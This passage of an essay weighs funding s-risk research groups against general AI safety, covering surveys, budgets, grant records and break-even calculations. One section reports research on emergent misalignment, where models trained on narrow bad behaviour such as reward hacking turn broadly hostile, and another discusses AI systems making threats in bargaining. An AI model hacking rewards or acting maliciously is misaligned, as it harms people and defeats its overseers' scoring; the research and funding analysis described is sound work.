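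It answers that happiness is harder than suffering to produce by accident, because what people value is complicated and suffering may be simpler. This argument is still theoretical. The closest thing to evidence is historical, since evolution produced many suffering animals without any intent, and farming added more as technology improved.

Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters and 20 philosophers and other academics. They asked participants to imagine that the first digital mind was an AI system created by 2040, and to rate the combined welfare of all digital minds ten years later from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). Of the 52 who answered, 20%, or about ten people, expected it to be negative.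 The mean rating was 4.4, just above neutral.

The pessimists mentioned painful training, a lack of legal protection, and developers who optimise for usefulness and ignore welfare. The optimists expected companies to prefer contented systems because these might be more productive and stable, and thought digital minds might be able to change their own unpleasant states.

These answers aren't estimates of how likely s-risks are, because a participant who chose 5 might still see a one in ten chance of disaster, and welfare could be slightly negative without the suffering being astronomical. The sample also probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds important. Still, the survey shows that many informed people expect digital minds to fare badly by default, which makes it harder to dismiss incidental s-risks as far-fetched. Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks longtermist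 researchers or funders directly how likely they think s-risks are.

An s-risk could deserve more money than extinction risk even if it were much less likely. Suppose extinction has a 10% chance and some s-risk a 0.1% chance, and both are equally easy to reduce. The s-risk then deserves more money if it would be over 100 times as bad, and donors disagree about whether it would be. Pedersen and Moss also found that effective altruists were fairly comfortable supporting low-probability, high-impact work, so improbability alone shouldn't deter them.

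Where an extra dollar should go depends largely on how good these guesses are. If 80,000 Hours has judged the odds correctly, donors with ordinary values are right to leave the field small. If its low estimate merely reflects a lack of research, the next dollar should fund research. The uncertainty is no reason to assume that the true probability is higher, because more research could just as well show that s-risks are less likely than their advocates think. That finding would also help donors decide.

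### Nobody may know what to do

Some people who take s-risks seriously don't work on them because they see nothing useful to do. 80,000 Hours knows of fewer high-impact opportunities in this area than for its top problems. It says current work consists mostly of research and encouraging others to join, and it advises people to understand the area well before trying to achieve anything more substantial.

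Commenters in *Discussion Thread* debated whether preventing extinction does more good at the margin than improving the futures in which humanity survives. Improving those futures includes reducing s-risks but is much broader. One commenter thought improving them was probably more important "but much less tractable", and another voted for preventing extinction mainly because of a "dim view" of the alternative's tractability. A third doubted that anyone could shape the values of a superintelligent AI, and knew of no uncontroversial values that ordinary efforts to control AI would leave out. One person disagreed, suspecting that the two kinds of work were about equally tractable, and mentioned political processes for digital minds as a possible area of work.

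These comments come from people who chose to take part, so they are weak evidence of how common each opinion is. But one commenter, who had come to effective altruism mainly through the Center for Reducing Suffering, was very unsure whether anyone could improve the far future, and cited recent posts by researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Distress or a lack of concern for suffering can't explain doubts like these.

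The best reply is that hardly anyone has looked. If the field never had more than 50 people, it has done at most 500 person-years of work since 2016, less than half of what AI safety now does in a single year. Ten years without an obvious success is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. It is still some evidence, because the people who looked were capable, and a clear success would have helped both their cause and their employers.

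Advocates expect avoiding terrible futures to be easier than reaching an ideal one, but they have no example of an averted s-risk, and it would be hard to recognise one. Of all the explanations, this is the most discouraging for donors who want to fund a proven intervention, though it is less of a problem for those willing to fund a search for one that may find nothing.

### Leaving the research to better AI

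Another reason to stay away is that AI systems may soon do the research better and more cheaply. Birnbaum makes this argument about research on digital minds, and much of it applies to s-risks. Future AI will probably find any fundamental insight that is within reach today, and with better tools, while problems that have to be solved before then may be too hard for the people working on them now. Present research would then achieve little, provided that the AI is reasonably well aligned with human aims.

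Birnbaum also gives several replies. Digital minds might arrive before any AI that can work out how to treat them. People would have to decide whether to trust the AI's answer, which may require them to have made a good deal of progress on their own. Some decisions may be hard to reverse by the time help comes. Birnbaum credits the philosopher Andreas Mogensen with the comparison to factory farming. People might have rejected factory farming if someone had proposed it from scratch, but it became entrenched before they had thought seriously about it.

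That comparison is the only historical evidence among the replies, and nobody can know whether earlier research would have stopped factory farms. Birnbaum concedes that moral concern often collapses once it becomes expensive, so commercial incentives could have overridden any norms early researchers had established. The case for urgency is probably better for research on conflict between AI systems, though it also concerns a situation that hasn't occurred yet. A good bargaining method is useless if developers learn of it after their systems have made irreversible threats.

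A donor can discount the value of present s-risk research by the chance that AI will do it later. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI will do the same work at almost no cost before any irreversible decision. Present research then makes a difference only in the remaining 30% of cases, so a dollar spent on it is worth three tenths of what it would otherwise be. A donor who had rated s-risk research ten times above the next best option would still choose it. The discount is probably smaller for general AI safety, because many people expect the risk of losing control of AI to peak soon.

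The prospect of AI help may be a good reason to delay this research, but it can't be the main reason the field is small. The field was already tiny in 2016, when far fewer people expected AI to do such research soon. Research programmes on digital minds have expanded despite the same prospect.

### What each explanation predicts

All of these explanations may be partly true, but each should produce evidence beyond the small number of people working on s-risks. The evidence so far best fits a shortage of known projects. It gives the least support to the ideas that people avoid s-risks because the topic is distressing or because they prefer hopeful causes. Those two explanations would make an extra dollar look most promising to donors of every moral outlook. A survey could help a lot to show which explanations are right by asking AI safety researchers and funders how heavily they weigh suffering,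 how likely they think s-risks are, and why they chose to work on or fund something else.

| Explanation | What one would observe if it were true | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Few people hold suffering-focused views | S-risk researchers weigh suffering much more heavily than other AI safety researchers do | The public gives suffering some extra weight; nobody seems to have compared the two groups of researchers |
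| The subject is distressing | Researchers leave because of the strain, and other grim causes stay small | AI safety has grown quickly; no data on why people leave s-risk research |
| Donors prefer hopeful projects | Funders turn down good proposals on s-risks and support cheerful ones of similar quality | Several large funders have supported the main group; no public record of rejections |
| People haven't heard of s-risks | The field grows once the idea becomes easy to find | Still no more than a few dozen people, four years after the 80,000 Hours profile |
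| The worst outcomes are very unlikely | Informed people give low estimates, and further research doesn't raise them | One guess without a number; in Caviola and Saad, a fifth expected digital minds to fare badly on balance |
| Nobody knows what to do | Sympathetic people work on other things and give tractability as the reason, while the field spends its money on research | Both are true, though the people giving this reason are a handful of commenters |
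| Better AI will do the research | The field shrinks as AI improves, and so do similar fields | Tiny since 2016; the main group has shrunk, but work on digital minds is growing |

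## Judging what the next dollar would do

If the field is small mainly because nobody knows of enough good projects, a donor can look at the projects that are asking for money. Five questions cover most of what there is to find out:

1. What would the donation buy?
2. Who would do the work?
3. Would another donor have paid for it?
4. What has similar money produced before?
5. Could the work do harm?

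The factors that reduce a gift's effect multiply. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of finding someone suitable to hire, and another donor would have covered half the salary anyway. A gift of $10,000 then pays for only $2,500 of extra work on average, without considering the quality of that work.

### What the requests would buy

The Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, which managing director Tristan Cook posted on 4 December 2025. The money would pay for one to three researchers to run experiments on AI models, one researcher to study strategy, a community coordinator and computing time. Part of it would also help keep 12 months' spending in reserve.

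The Center didn't price these items separately. In 2024 it spent about $90,000 per employee, excluding premises, grants and depreciation. At that rate, three new people would cost $270,000 a year, leaving $130,000 for computing and reserves. Five would cost $450,000, more than the whole appeal. So the $400,000 would pay for roughly three or four extra people for one year.

It is less clear that the Center on Long-Term Risk needed the appeal to hire them. It ended 2024 with £2.52 million in unrestricted reserves, which it can spend on any of its work. That would last 20 months at its planned 2025 spending rate, and it budgeted for a £478,000 surplus that year. Its reserves exceeded its 12-month target by about £1.0 million ($1.36 million). This excess could pay for a $400,000 expansion for more than two years, even if the Center raised its reserve target to match the bigger budget.

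Unless 2025 went much worse than planned, the Center could have started hiring before any donor replied. Its trustees may still hesitate to create permanent posts from savings, and new donations could reassure them. But a donation that only reassures trustees is worth less than one that funds a salary nobody else could pay.

The Center for Reducing Suffering has much smaller reserves. It had $75,000 saved and expected to spend at least $200,000 in 2026, so its savings would have lasted about four and a half months. It asked for $200,000 in two tiers. The first $100,000 would keep its key staff, and the full amount would support the equivalent of three full-time people, a larger introductory fellowship and more in-person events. In its post for donors, it said its funding gap was $150,000 or more and that it might not use money beyond that until later.

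Donors can easily misread an appeal with tiers. Suppose an organization needs the first $100,000 to keep its key staff and would spend anything beyond that on expansion. If other people will give $120,000 regardless, someone who adds $10,000 pays for part of the expansion, even if they gave to keep the key staff. Only a donor who expects the others to give less than $100,000 is paying to keep those staff.

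Neither group seems to have announced how much it raised, but later staffing changes at the Center on Long-Term Risk give some clues. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that one researcher left its experimental team in May for a sabbatical at another organisation, and may stay there, while a new researcher joined in June. The team the appeal was meant to enlarge had therefore not grown by midsummer. The Center's November staff page included someone who manages its research community, so it may have filled the coordinator's post.

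The Center for Reducing Suffering still had a team of seven in July 2026. Seven months at $200,000 a year would cost about $117,000, so unless the center cut pay or hours, it must have found at least $40,000 beyond its reserves. That doesn't show whether it reached even the first tier.

### Who would do the work

In an undated reply to a reader on the EA Forum, the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that talent and funding were both important constraints on reducing s-risks, and that giving around $100,000 a year could have a large impact. Events in 2025 and 2026 suggest that talent was the tighter constraint, at least for the Center.

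The Center on Long-Term Risk finds researchers mainly through its summer fellowship, which took ten fellows in 2023 and ten in 2024. In 2025 the Center received a record number of applications but took four fellows, keeping the group small so that they would have good mentors and meet its standard for hiring. It took eight in 2026.

There could still be a shortage of suitable people despite record applications. Applying takes little effort, and interest in AI safety has grown in general, so having more applicants doesn't necessarily mean that more people could do this research well. Each fellow also needs an experienced supervisor, and the changes of leadership in 2025 probably made supervisors scarcer. Money can't replace them quickly, though it can pay outsiders to help. One of the 2026 fellows has a mentor from outside the Center.

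The shortage is clearest in the Center's work on safe Pareto improvements, which are arrangements that would let AI systems bargain with less destructive results, whatever the outcome of the bargaining. Imagine two systems that each lose 10 units if talks fail and they carry out their threats. They agree in advance that whenever they would have carried out the threats, they will instead do something harmless that leaves each of them one unit worse off. This changes nothing if talks succeed, but if talks fail, both systems are better off than they would have been, and so is anyone the threats would have hurt. One way to build such an arrangement is a surrogate goal, which diverts threats towards something harmless.

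In summer 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk said progress on this subject was "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity". It responded with a four-week online course in August, requiring five to seven hours a week, which would also help it judge possible recruits. A group that lacked only money would probably have hired straight away. A donor who wants more of this research might therefore do more good by paying for training or persuading a qualified person to apply than by adding to the general budget.

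### What happened to the CLR Fund

The Center on Long-Term Risk also runs the CLR Fund, which supports outside researchers and students and makes no grants to the Center itself. Its past grants give some idea of how much money people outside the two main groups can use. The Center's *CLR Fund* page lists 46 grants from September 2018 to March 2026, worth about $1.6 million. The table counts each grant in the year of its first payment and each payment in the year the recipient got it, with other currencies converted roughly into dollars.

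| Year | New grants | Total paid | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | $53,000 | $27,450 to free a philosophy student from teaching |
| 2019 | 6 | $217,000 | $81,503 to free a philosopher from teaching |
| 2020 | 5 | $286,000 | $95,596 for a master's degree |
| 2021 | 7 | $550,000 | $251,060 for research on bargaining at the University of Michigan |
| 2022 | 8 | $247,000 | $85,144 for a master's degree |
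| 2023 | 5 | $98,000 | $38,511 for a master's degree |
| 2024 | 10 | $170,000 | about $50,000 for a master's degree |
| 2025 | 1 | $1,300 | $1,300 for research on misaligned AI models |
| 2026, to March | 2 | $6,600 | $5,000 for research on harmful scenarios |

Much of the 2021 peak came from the Michigan grant, which funded research whose merit the fund managers disagreed about. Excluding that grant, the fund paid out about $300,000 that year, close to its totals for 2020 and 2022. It is more striking that the fund nearly stopped making grants in 2025, after making ten the year before.

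The fund had money, so an empty account isn't the explanation. The Center on Long-Term Risk recorded a fund balance of £118,787 at the end of 2022, £128,044 at the end of 2023, and £127,507 (about $160,000) at the start of 2025. Its accounts record spending as soon as the charity has an obligation to pay, so it probably hadn't promised this money to anyone. The balances are a weaker guide to earlier years because the Effective Altruism Foundation in Switzerland paid many of the grants from its own accounts until 2024.

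A shortage of good applicants fits the record better. As early as 2019, the Center on Long-Term Risk gave $39,200 to the Wild Animal Initiative for work outside the fund's main priorities, partly because of the "large amount of funding available". In 2024, about $147,000 of the $170,000 went to university degrees and only $24,000 to research projects. The managers also held back money they could have spent. When one team asked for $75,000 to model races to build powerful technology, the managers gave it $20,000 after outside advisers raised doubts.

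The supply of applicants may have depended on the Center's staff. Two grants in 2024 paid people to work with the staff on projects before becoming fellows. The Center's cuts to community work and its smaller fellowship in 2025 probably left fewer newcomers to fund. The fund has had the same three managers since 2023, so a change of managers doesn't explain the drop.

It is also possible that other funders had taken over. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on new technologies, both paid for work at the Center on what makes AI models spiteful. A researcher studying bargaining between AI systems might apply to the foundation first. But the foundation's $10 million multi-agent fund came too late to explain what happened in 2025.

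Counts of applications and rejections would help settle this. A donor considering the CLR Fund can decide without them, since extra money would probably have sat unused in 2025 under either explanation. But which explanation is right matters for the field as a whole. If good applicants are scarce, more money won't produce much more research for now. If other funders are paying good applicants, the field is better funded than the CLR Fund's record suggests.

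### Whether another donor would have paid

The Center on Long-Term Risk was short of money in late 2022. It cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts, to make its money last six months. It asked for at least $750,000, which would extend this to nine months, and set a main goal of $2.17 million and a stretch goal of $3.18 million. Its accounts confirm the shortage, showing about £970,000 in readily spendable unrestricted funds at the end of 2022, enough for six months at its 2023 rate of spending.

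The gifts listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fundraiser 2022* (2022) add up to about $1.5 million, which is twice the minimum goal but well short of the main goal. Two anonymous donors gave more than 90% of that, one with $1 million and the other with €387,000.

The Center ended 2023, the year of the "shortfall", with a surplus of £1.04 million. The listed gifts were worth about £1.25 million. If all of that money reached the British charity in 2023, the Center would have run a small deficit without it. The appeal as a whole therefore made a real difference to the Center's finances, but it is much harder to say what any one of the small gifts changed.

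One reader asked the Center on Long-Term Risk whether a gift of $1,000 would be wasted if the Center missed its goals. The Center replied that the gift would still help to delay or avoid cuts, and would be lost only if the organisation became insolvent, which was very unlikely. That answer is fair if too little money comes in, but it leaves out the opposite case, in which large donors give enough anyway and the $1,000 goes into reserves. Something like this happened in 2023, but nobody could have known that in advance, and a donor deciding in December 2022 had good reason to think the money was needed.

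Large funders still matter more to the Center than small ones. The accounts list income from "related parties" (people or organisations with close ties to the charity) but don't name them.

| Period | Total income | From related parties | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | £3.38 million | £2.73 million | £0.64 million |
| 2023 | £3.04 million | £1.63 million | £1.41 million |
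| 2024 | £2.31 million | £0.47 million | £1.84 million |

Taken at face value, the figures show that money from unconnected donors nearly tripled while money from connected ones fell by more than four fifths. Some of this shift may only reflect how donors were classified, because the chair of the trustees resigned in July 2023 and a funder can stop counting as a related party when a trustee with ties to it leaves. Either way, the Center received plenty of money from other sources in 2024, so the effect of a new donor's gift depends partly on how those sources would respond to it.

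Macroscopic Ventures is the funder whose response to a new donation matters most. It has taken the Center's advice on grants in the past, and it gives away far more each year than the two s-risk groups spend. Suppose it would reduce its grant to the Center by 60 cents for every extra dollar that others give. A new dollar then adds 40 cents to the Center's budget and frees 60 cents for whatever Macroscopic would fund next, so Macroscopic in effect chooses where that part of the donation goes. If its next choice is also work on s-risks, the loss is small. Outsiders can't tell what the true figure is, so a donor would need to ask both Macroscopic and the Center.

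Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another large donor. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* records $200,000 from him in 2025, half as much as the Center sought that December. He gave it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks several people to estimate how much good more money would do at each applicant. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the size of each recommended grant is based on those estimates. The grant therefore suggests that some informed outsiders thought the Center could use more money well in 2025.

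The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) comes closer to showing what the next dollar would do. It lists how much more each group would have received if the funder had had another $5 million or $15 million. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, would have received nothing from an extra $5 million and $180,000 from an extra $15 million. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would have received $20,000 and $220,000 respectively. If Macroscopic published a list like this for its own grants, donors could see whether the s-risk groups would be among the first to get extra money or had already received as much as Macroscopic thought they could use.

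The Center for Reducing Suffering gets all its money from individuals, so a new gift is less likely to displace an institutional grant, which counts in favor of giving there. But the group was only beginning to explore outside funding in late 2025, so its lack of institutional support doesn't show whether large funders would consider its work worth funding.

### What similar money has produced

The Center on Long-Term Risk's best-known recent results concern emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious more generally. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. The Center collaborated on the original paper. It also contributed to work showing that training on examples of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how people score it, can cause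 the same effect, and that the effect can occur even when the training examples contain no bad behaviour.

The Center then led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. Researchers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, then leave it out afterwards. The model tends to learn to behave this way only when told to. According to the Center, OpenAI and Anthropic both followed up the research on emergent misalignment, and Anthropic found that inoculation prompting prevented reward hacking and the wider misalignment that came with it.

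For a group with a budget of about $2 million a year, this is a good record of getting AI companies' attention. It is less useful for judging what would have happened without the Center. Other groups shared the work on the original paper, and the Center itself describes some of Anthropic's research on inoculation prompting as "concurrent". If Anthropic already had the idea, the Center may have sped up the technique's development by some months and tested it independently, but other researchers would probably have developed it anyway.

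The technique is also still under examination. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk published a paper on an improved version and another, *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, which questions how researchers had interpreted some of the evidence. The Center deserves some credit for publishing problems with a method it favours.

This research bears less directly on s-risks than on AI safety. The Center argues that an AI with a malicious character would be an especially bad failure in terms of suffering, since it might harm people on purpose instead of merely ignoring them. For the research to prevent an s-risk, a future AI would have to be at risk of acquiring such a character, gaining enormous power and wanting to use it to cause suffering. Methods that work on today's models would also have to work on that AI, and its developers would have to use them. All of this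 could happen, but AI companies have commercial reasons to stop their models from turning hostile, so they would probably pay for much of the research themselves. In 2026 the Center decided to focus specifically on malevolent characters, which should make its work more relevant to s-risks.

Work on safe Pareto improvements is more directly connected to s-risks but has produced less so far. At the end of 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk planned to turn its drafts into "fully fleshed-out, concrete, practical asks" for AI companies. It held a workshop on the proposals in February 2026, where outsiders stressed the need to clarify the basic concepts and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. In April the Center published a research agenda instead of requests. It has since reported early tests of whether models would make rash commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. Publishing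 an agenda may well have been the right response to criticism, but the work most specific to s-risks was still at an early stage several years after the Center first discussed surrogate goals.

Outside opinions of the Center on Long-Term Risk are mixed, and the Center chose which ones to publish in its 2022 appeal. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had seen it "occasionally make small amounts of legible-to-me progress". He would have praised it more if it had spent less effort on what he considered "obvious dead-ends", but he was glad that someone was attempting the job. Lukas Finnveden of Open Philanthropy wrote that its staff had shown they could produce new knowledge and that he had learnt a lot from them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left the Center to join OpenAI, thought it did the best thinking anywhere on s-risks and AI cooperation.

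Soares's comment is the most informative, because a group raising money has no reason to invent a lukewarm testimonial. All of these opinions predate the experiments on emergent misalignment, and several of the people they describe have since left. The Center also acknowledged in its review of 2022 that a series of posts on conflict between AI systems "didn't get much engagement" and that it had not shared most of that year's research with the people it was for.

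Some of the clearest results of funding are the recipients' later careers. The Center on Long-Term Risk paid Anthony DiGiovanni about $83,000 during graduate school, and he now leads its work on safe Pareto improvements. Niels Warncke received £3,200 for a project, then became a fellow and later led the Center's experimental research. Johannes Treutlein received about $145,000 for a master's degree and now works at Truthful AI, a research group, where in 2026 he co-led a paper to which Warncke contributed. Nathaniel Sauerberg received $15,277 to do research instead of teaching and has since mentored a fellow.

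Those four people account for about 15% of the money the fund has paid out. It's easy to pick out successes in hindsight, and some of them would have entered the field without a grant. DiGiovanni, for example, had already won a place on the Center's fellowship. Still, if a few grants of this size helped to supply the people who lead the Center's research, paying for training looks better than the fund's short list of finished projects would suggest. The benefits take years to appear, though. The fund first paid DiGiovanni in 2020.

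The Center for Reducing Suffering is harder to assess. On about $125,000 a year, it has produced free books and essays and an introductory fellowship, which opened for a second round in late 2025. Its influence depends on what readers and fellows do later. A donor could ask how many first-round fellows went on to work on s-risks and what they would have done otherwise.

### Whether the work could do harm

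The Center calls its research on this problem "strategic readiness". Its researchers look for ways an intervention could backfire, conditions under which it would be safe, and events that would show the time had come to act. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2025* (2025) describes this as one of two new agendas on which the research team had made substantial progress. Most of the results aren't public, though the Center has published a memo on what makes an intervention "robust".

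The Center on Long-Term Risk has studied cases where promoting its own proposals for safe Pareto improvements could undermine them. For example, an AI with a surrogate goal might stop making concessions because it doesn't really mind losing the harmless thing that other systems now threaten. When those systems find that their threats no longer work, they might go back to threatening people, perhaps with more force than before. The arrangement is safe only if the AI bargains just as it would have without the surrogate goal, and a developer who copied the idea carelessly could miss this.

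Research on malicious models carries a different danger, since a method for producing a spiteful AI in the laboratory could help someone who wanted to build one. Publicity also carries risks. In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk said that its caution in communicating about s-risks limited its outreach. When its fund gave $47,409 to Animal Ethics to promote research on wild animal suffering, the Center noted that careless activists might do harm, for instance by calling for the destruction of rainforests. It decided to check whether such funding was robustly valuable before giving more. The risks of publicity are a bigger issue for the Center for Reducing Suffering than for the Center on Long-Term Risk, because outreach is a larger part of its work and it plans to reach new audiences through video.

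The risk of backfire can greatly reduce an intervention's expected benefit or even make it negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intervention has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good, a 5% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and otherwise does nothing. The expected benefit is 10 minus 5, or 5 units, half of what it would be without the risk. If the harm would be 200 units, the expected benefit is zero. If the chance of that larger harm is 6%, the expected result is a loss of 2 units, and the donor would do better to keep the money.

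Neglectedness doesn't justify funding a project like that. In the standard formula, a small existing budget magnifies the effect of each additional dollar, so if that effect is harmful, a dollar spent early in a tiny field does more harm. The number of people working on an intervention doesn't show whether it helps or hurts.

The same numbers show why research on backfire could be worth funding. Take the last case, with a 10% chance of 100 units of good and a 6% chance of 200 units of harm. A donor who knows only these odds should do nothing, which yields zero benefit. If research could reveal the outcome in advance, people could go ahead only when the intervention would help, and the expected benefit would be 10 units. Real research will never be that reliable, and some of these questions may have no answer until it is too late to act. But even imperfect research can provide part of that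 benefit if the people who might use the intervention pay attention to the findings.

Paying for theoretical work is therefore safer than paying to put an untested proposal into AI systems, and most of the money the two groups requested is for research, training and outreach, not for changes to deployed AI. The risk rises as proposals get closer to use. In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk wanted to hire one researcher for strategic readiness. By summer 2026 it described its research as two streams, model characters and safe Pareto improvements, with a single summer fellow working on broader s-risk strategy. A donor who takes backfire seriously could offer to fund the strategic readiness post and ask the Center to show more of that research to outside reviewers before it takes its proposals to AI companies.

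## A worked comparison with general AI safety funding

Suppose a donor in December 2026 has $1 million to give either to two s-risk research groups, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, or to groups doing general AI safety research. Nobody can calculate how much good each gift would do, but the donor can work out how effective s-risk research would have to be for the s-risk gift to do more good, and then ask whether it is plausibly that effective.

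### The inputs

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Two s-risk groups' budgets, 2025 | $2.1 million | Measured |
| All work that reduces s-risks, weighted, 2025 | $3.5–40 million | Estimated |
| Philanthropy for AI safety, 2025 | $566 million | Measured, with some overlap |
| The same two groups' budgets, 2026 | $2.6 million | Estimated |
| Philanthropy for AI safety, 2026 | $1.85 billion | Estimated |
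| How fast returns diminish | logarithmic, square-root or linear | Assumed |
| Share of the gift that other donors would not have covered | s-risks 50%, AI safety 70% | Assumed |
| Share the recipients can use well | s-risks 60%, AI safety 80% | Assumed |
| Share of the benefit left after allowing for harm | s-risks 70%, AI safety 90% | Assumed |

The AI safety totals come from adding up the funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which the grantmaking platform Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026. The total for 2025 is far above the $220 million in PierreChuzeville's model, and it is more plausible because Coefficient Giving alone published $324 million of grants from its AI fund that year. The total may be too high, because some grants appear under two funders and $85 million came from a Coefficient fund for catastrophic risks in general. It may also be too low, because Manifund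 notes that Coefficient's public database leaves out some large AI grants. On this count, AI safety had about 270 times as much money as the two s-risk groups, compared with about 100 times using the $220 million figure.

The higher total also raises the upper end of the broad count of s-risk work, which includes up to 5% of general AI safety funding. Excluding Macroscopic Ventures' $30 million, which the broad count weights separately, the higher total is $536 million. Five per cent of that is about $27 million, so the broad count for 2025 could be as high as $40 million.

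The 2026 figures are less reliable. The $1.85 billion is what funders expect to give, and $1 billion of it is Coefficient's allocation to all catastrophic risks, so the total is probably too high. The $2.6 million estimate assumes that both s-risk groups raised everything they asked for in late 2025.

### The break-even point

Let q be the scale × tractability of s-risk work relative to AI safety work. It equals the good done by a 1% rise in s-risk funding divided by the good done by a 1% rise in AI safety funding, if both fields had the same budget. Under logarithmic returns, q is the same even if the budgets differ, because a 1% rise in a field's funding does the same amount of good whatever its budget.

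If R_s is the money in s-risk work and R_a the money in AI safety, an extra dollar does more good in s-risk work when

> q > R_s ÷ R_a

If s-risk work receives $3 million and AI safety receives $500 million, q has to exceed 0.6%. If s-risk work instead receives $50 million, q has to exceed 10%. With the two groups' actual $2.1 million and AI safety's $566 million, q has to exceed 0.37%.

A 10% rise costs $210,000 for the s-risk groups and $57 million for AI safety. If q is 0.37%, the $210,000 does 0.37% as much good as the $57 million, so a dollar does the same amount of good in either area.

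### A million dollars is a lot for this field

A $1 million gift is almost half of what the two s-risk groups spend in a year, so its last dollar would do noticeably less than its first. The formula ignores this because it assumes the gift is small relative to existing spending in both areas. With R in millions of dollars, the whole gift adds k × ln((R + 1) ÷ R) of progress, compared with k × 1/R without the correction. For the s-risk groups, the correction reduces progress by 18%, from 0.48k to 0.39k. For AI safety, the difference is negligible. The break-even q therefore rises from 0.37% to 0.45%.

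Using a yearly budget exaggerates the effect, because research stays useful after the year it was funded. The two groups have spent roughly $10 million since 2022, and the loss is only about 5% when calculated from that total.

The donor could also split the million between the s-risk groups and AI safety, which is the best choice if q is between 0.37% and 0.55%. The first dollar to the s-risk groups is worth giving once q is above 0.37%, but the last dollar is worth giving only if q is above 0.55%. At 0.45%, where giving the whole million to either one would be equally good, the best split gives the s-risk groups about $450,000.

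### If returns diminish more slowly

With square-root returns, the break-even q is the square root of R_s ÷ R_a, which is 6.1% instead of 0.37%, or 6.7% after correcting for the size of the gift. With linear returns, the amount already spent makes no difference, so q has to exceed 100%, meaning s-risk work would have to be the better cause for reasons other than its lack of funding.

A donor can get some idea of which curve fits by asking how much more money a field could use if funders accepted projects half as cost-effective. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, an essay on the EA Forum, shows how the spread of opportunities relates to the shape of returns. If accepting those projects doubles the amount the field can spend, returns are logarithmic, and if it quadruples the amount, returns grow with the square root of spending.

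Funders use more than one curve. The essay reports that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) treated the returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 modelled GiveWell's recommended charities with returns that diminish more slowly than a square root. On that curve, the s-risk gift would need a q of about 13%.

In a comment on the essay, Cotton-Barratt still leaned towards his logarithmic model for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs. He thought the flatter curves might suit research funding, since a funder who advertises will find plenty of mediocre research to pay for. Both descriptions fit s-risks to some degree, because the field is looking for a few important ideas and its donors pay for researchers' time.

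### Discounts for replacement, hiring and harm

Other donors may give less because of the gift. For the s-risk groups, the table assumes that half of the million replaces money that Macroscopic Ventures or another donor would have given. The same problem exists in AI safety, where Coefficient gave 72% of the 2025 total and could cut its grant to a group that finds another donor. The table assumes that 30% of the gift replaces other money there.

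The recipients also have to be able to use the money. In late 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk asked for $400,000 and the Center for Reducing Suffering for $200,000. Together they asked for $600,000, which suggests that they could use about 60% of a $1 million gift. Multiplying this 60% by the discount for replaced gifts slightly understates the value of the gift to s-risk work, because the groups could use more of the million if other donors gave less.

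AI safety groups may also be running into limits on how much money they can use well. In PierreChuzeville's model, the field uses only $920 million well in 2028, about half of what funders expect to give in 2026. The assumed 80% is therefore generous unless the donor picks a group that is short of money. At 40%, the final break-even q would halve.

The table discounts s-risk work by 30% and AI safety work by 10% because both can backfire. These figures are guesses.

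After these discounts but before the allowance for harm, the s-risk gift adds the equivalent of $300,000 to its field, and the AI safety gift adds the equivalent of $560,000 to its own. The break-even q rises from 0.45% to 0.95%.

### Results

Each cell gives the q that the s-risk gift needs before and after the three discounts. All the figures account for the size of the gift.

| Money in s-risk work and in AI safety | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns | Linear returns |
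|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers: $3m and $500m | 0.69%, 1.5% | 8.3%, 19% | 100%, 240% |
| Round numbers: $50m and $500m | 10%, 24% | 32%, 76% | 100%, 240% |
| 2025, narrow count: $2.1m and $566m | 0.45%, 0.95% | 6.7%, 15% | 100%, 240% |
| 2025, low broad count: $3.5m and $566m | 0.70%, 1.5% | 8.4%, 19% | 100%, 240% |
| 2025, high broad count: $40m and $566m | 7.1%, 17% | 27%, 64% | 100%, 240% |
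| 2026, narrow count: $2.6m and $1.85bn | 0.17%, 0.36% | 4.1%, 9.2% | 100%, 240% |

The narrow and broad rows need different values of q. For the broad count, q has to describe all the work that reduces s-risks, but for the narrow count it describes only what the two groups add, which is less.

To see which inputs matter most, start from the discounted 0.95% and change one at a time.

| Input | Values tried | q needed |
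|---|---|---|
| Return curve | logarithmic, square-root, linear | 0.95%, 15%, 240% |
| Money in s-risk work, with indirect work at its highest weight | $2.1m, $40m | 0.95%, 17% |
| Benefit of s-risk work left after harm | 100%, 10% | 0.67%, 6.7% |
| Money in AI safety | $1.85bn, $220m | 0.29%, 2.4% |
| Share of the s-risk gift that others would not have covered | 100%, 20% | 0.51%, 2.3% |
| Share the s-risk groups can use | 100%, 30% | 0.60%, 1.8% |
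| The two groups' budgets, 2025 or 2024 | $2.1m, $3.1m | 0.95%, 1.4% |

The break-even point depends more on the return curve than on anything else in the table, and no donor can look that curve up. Better accounts for the two groups would hardly change the result. Harm is a special case, because if it reduces the expected benefit to zero, no value of q is high enough.

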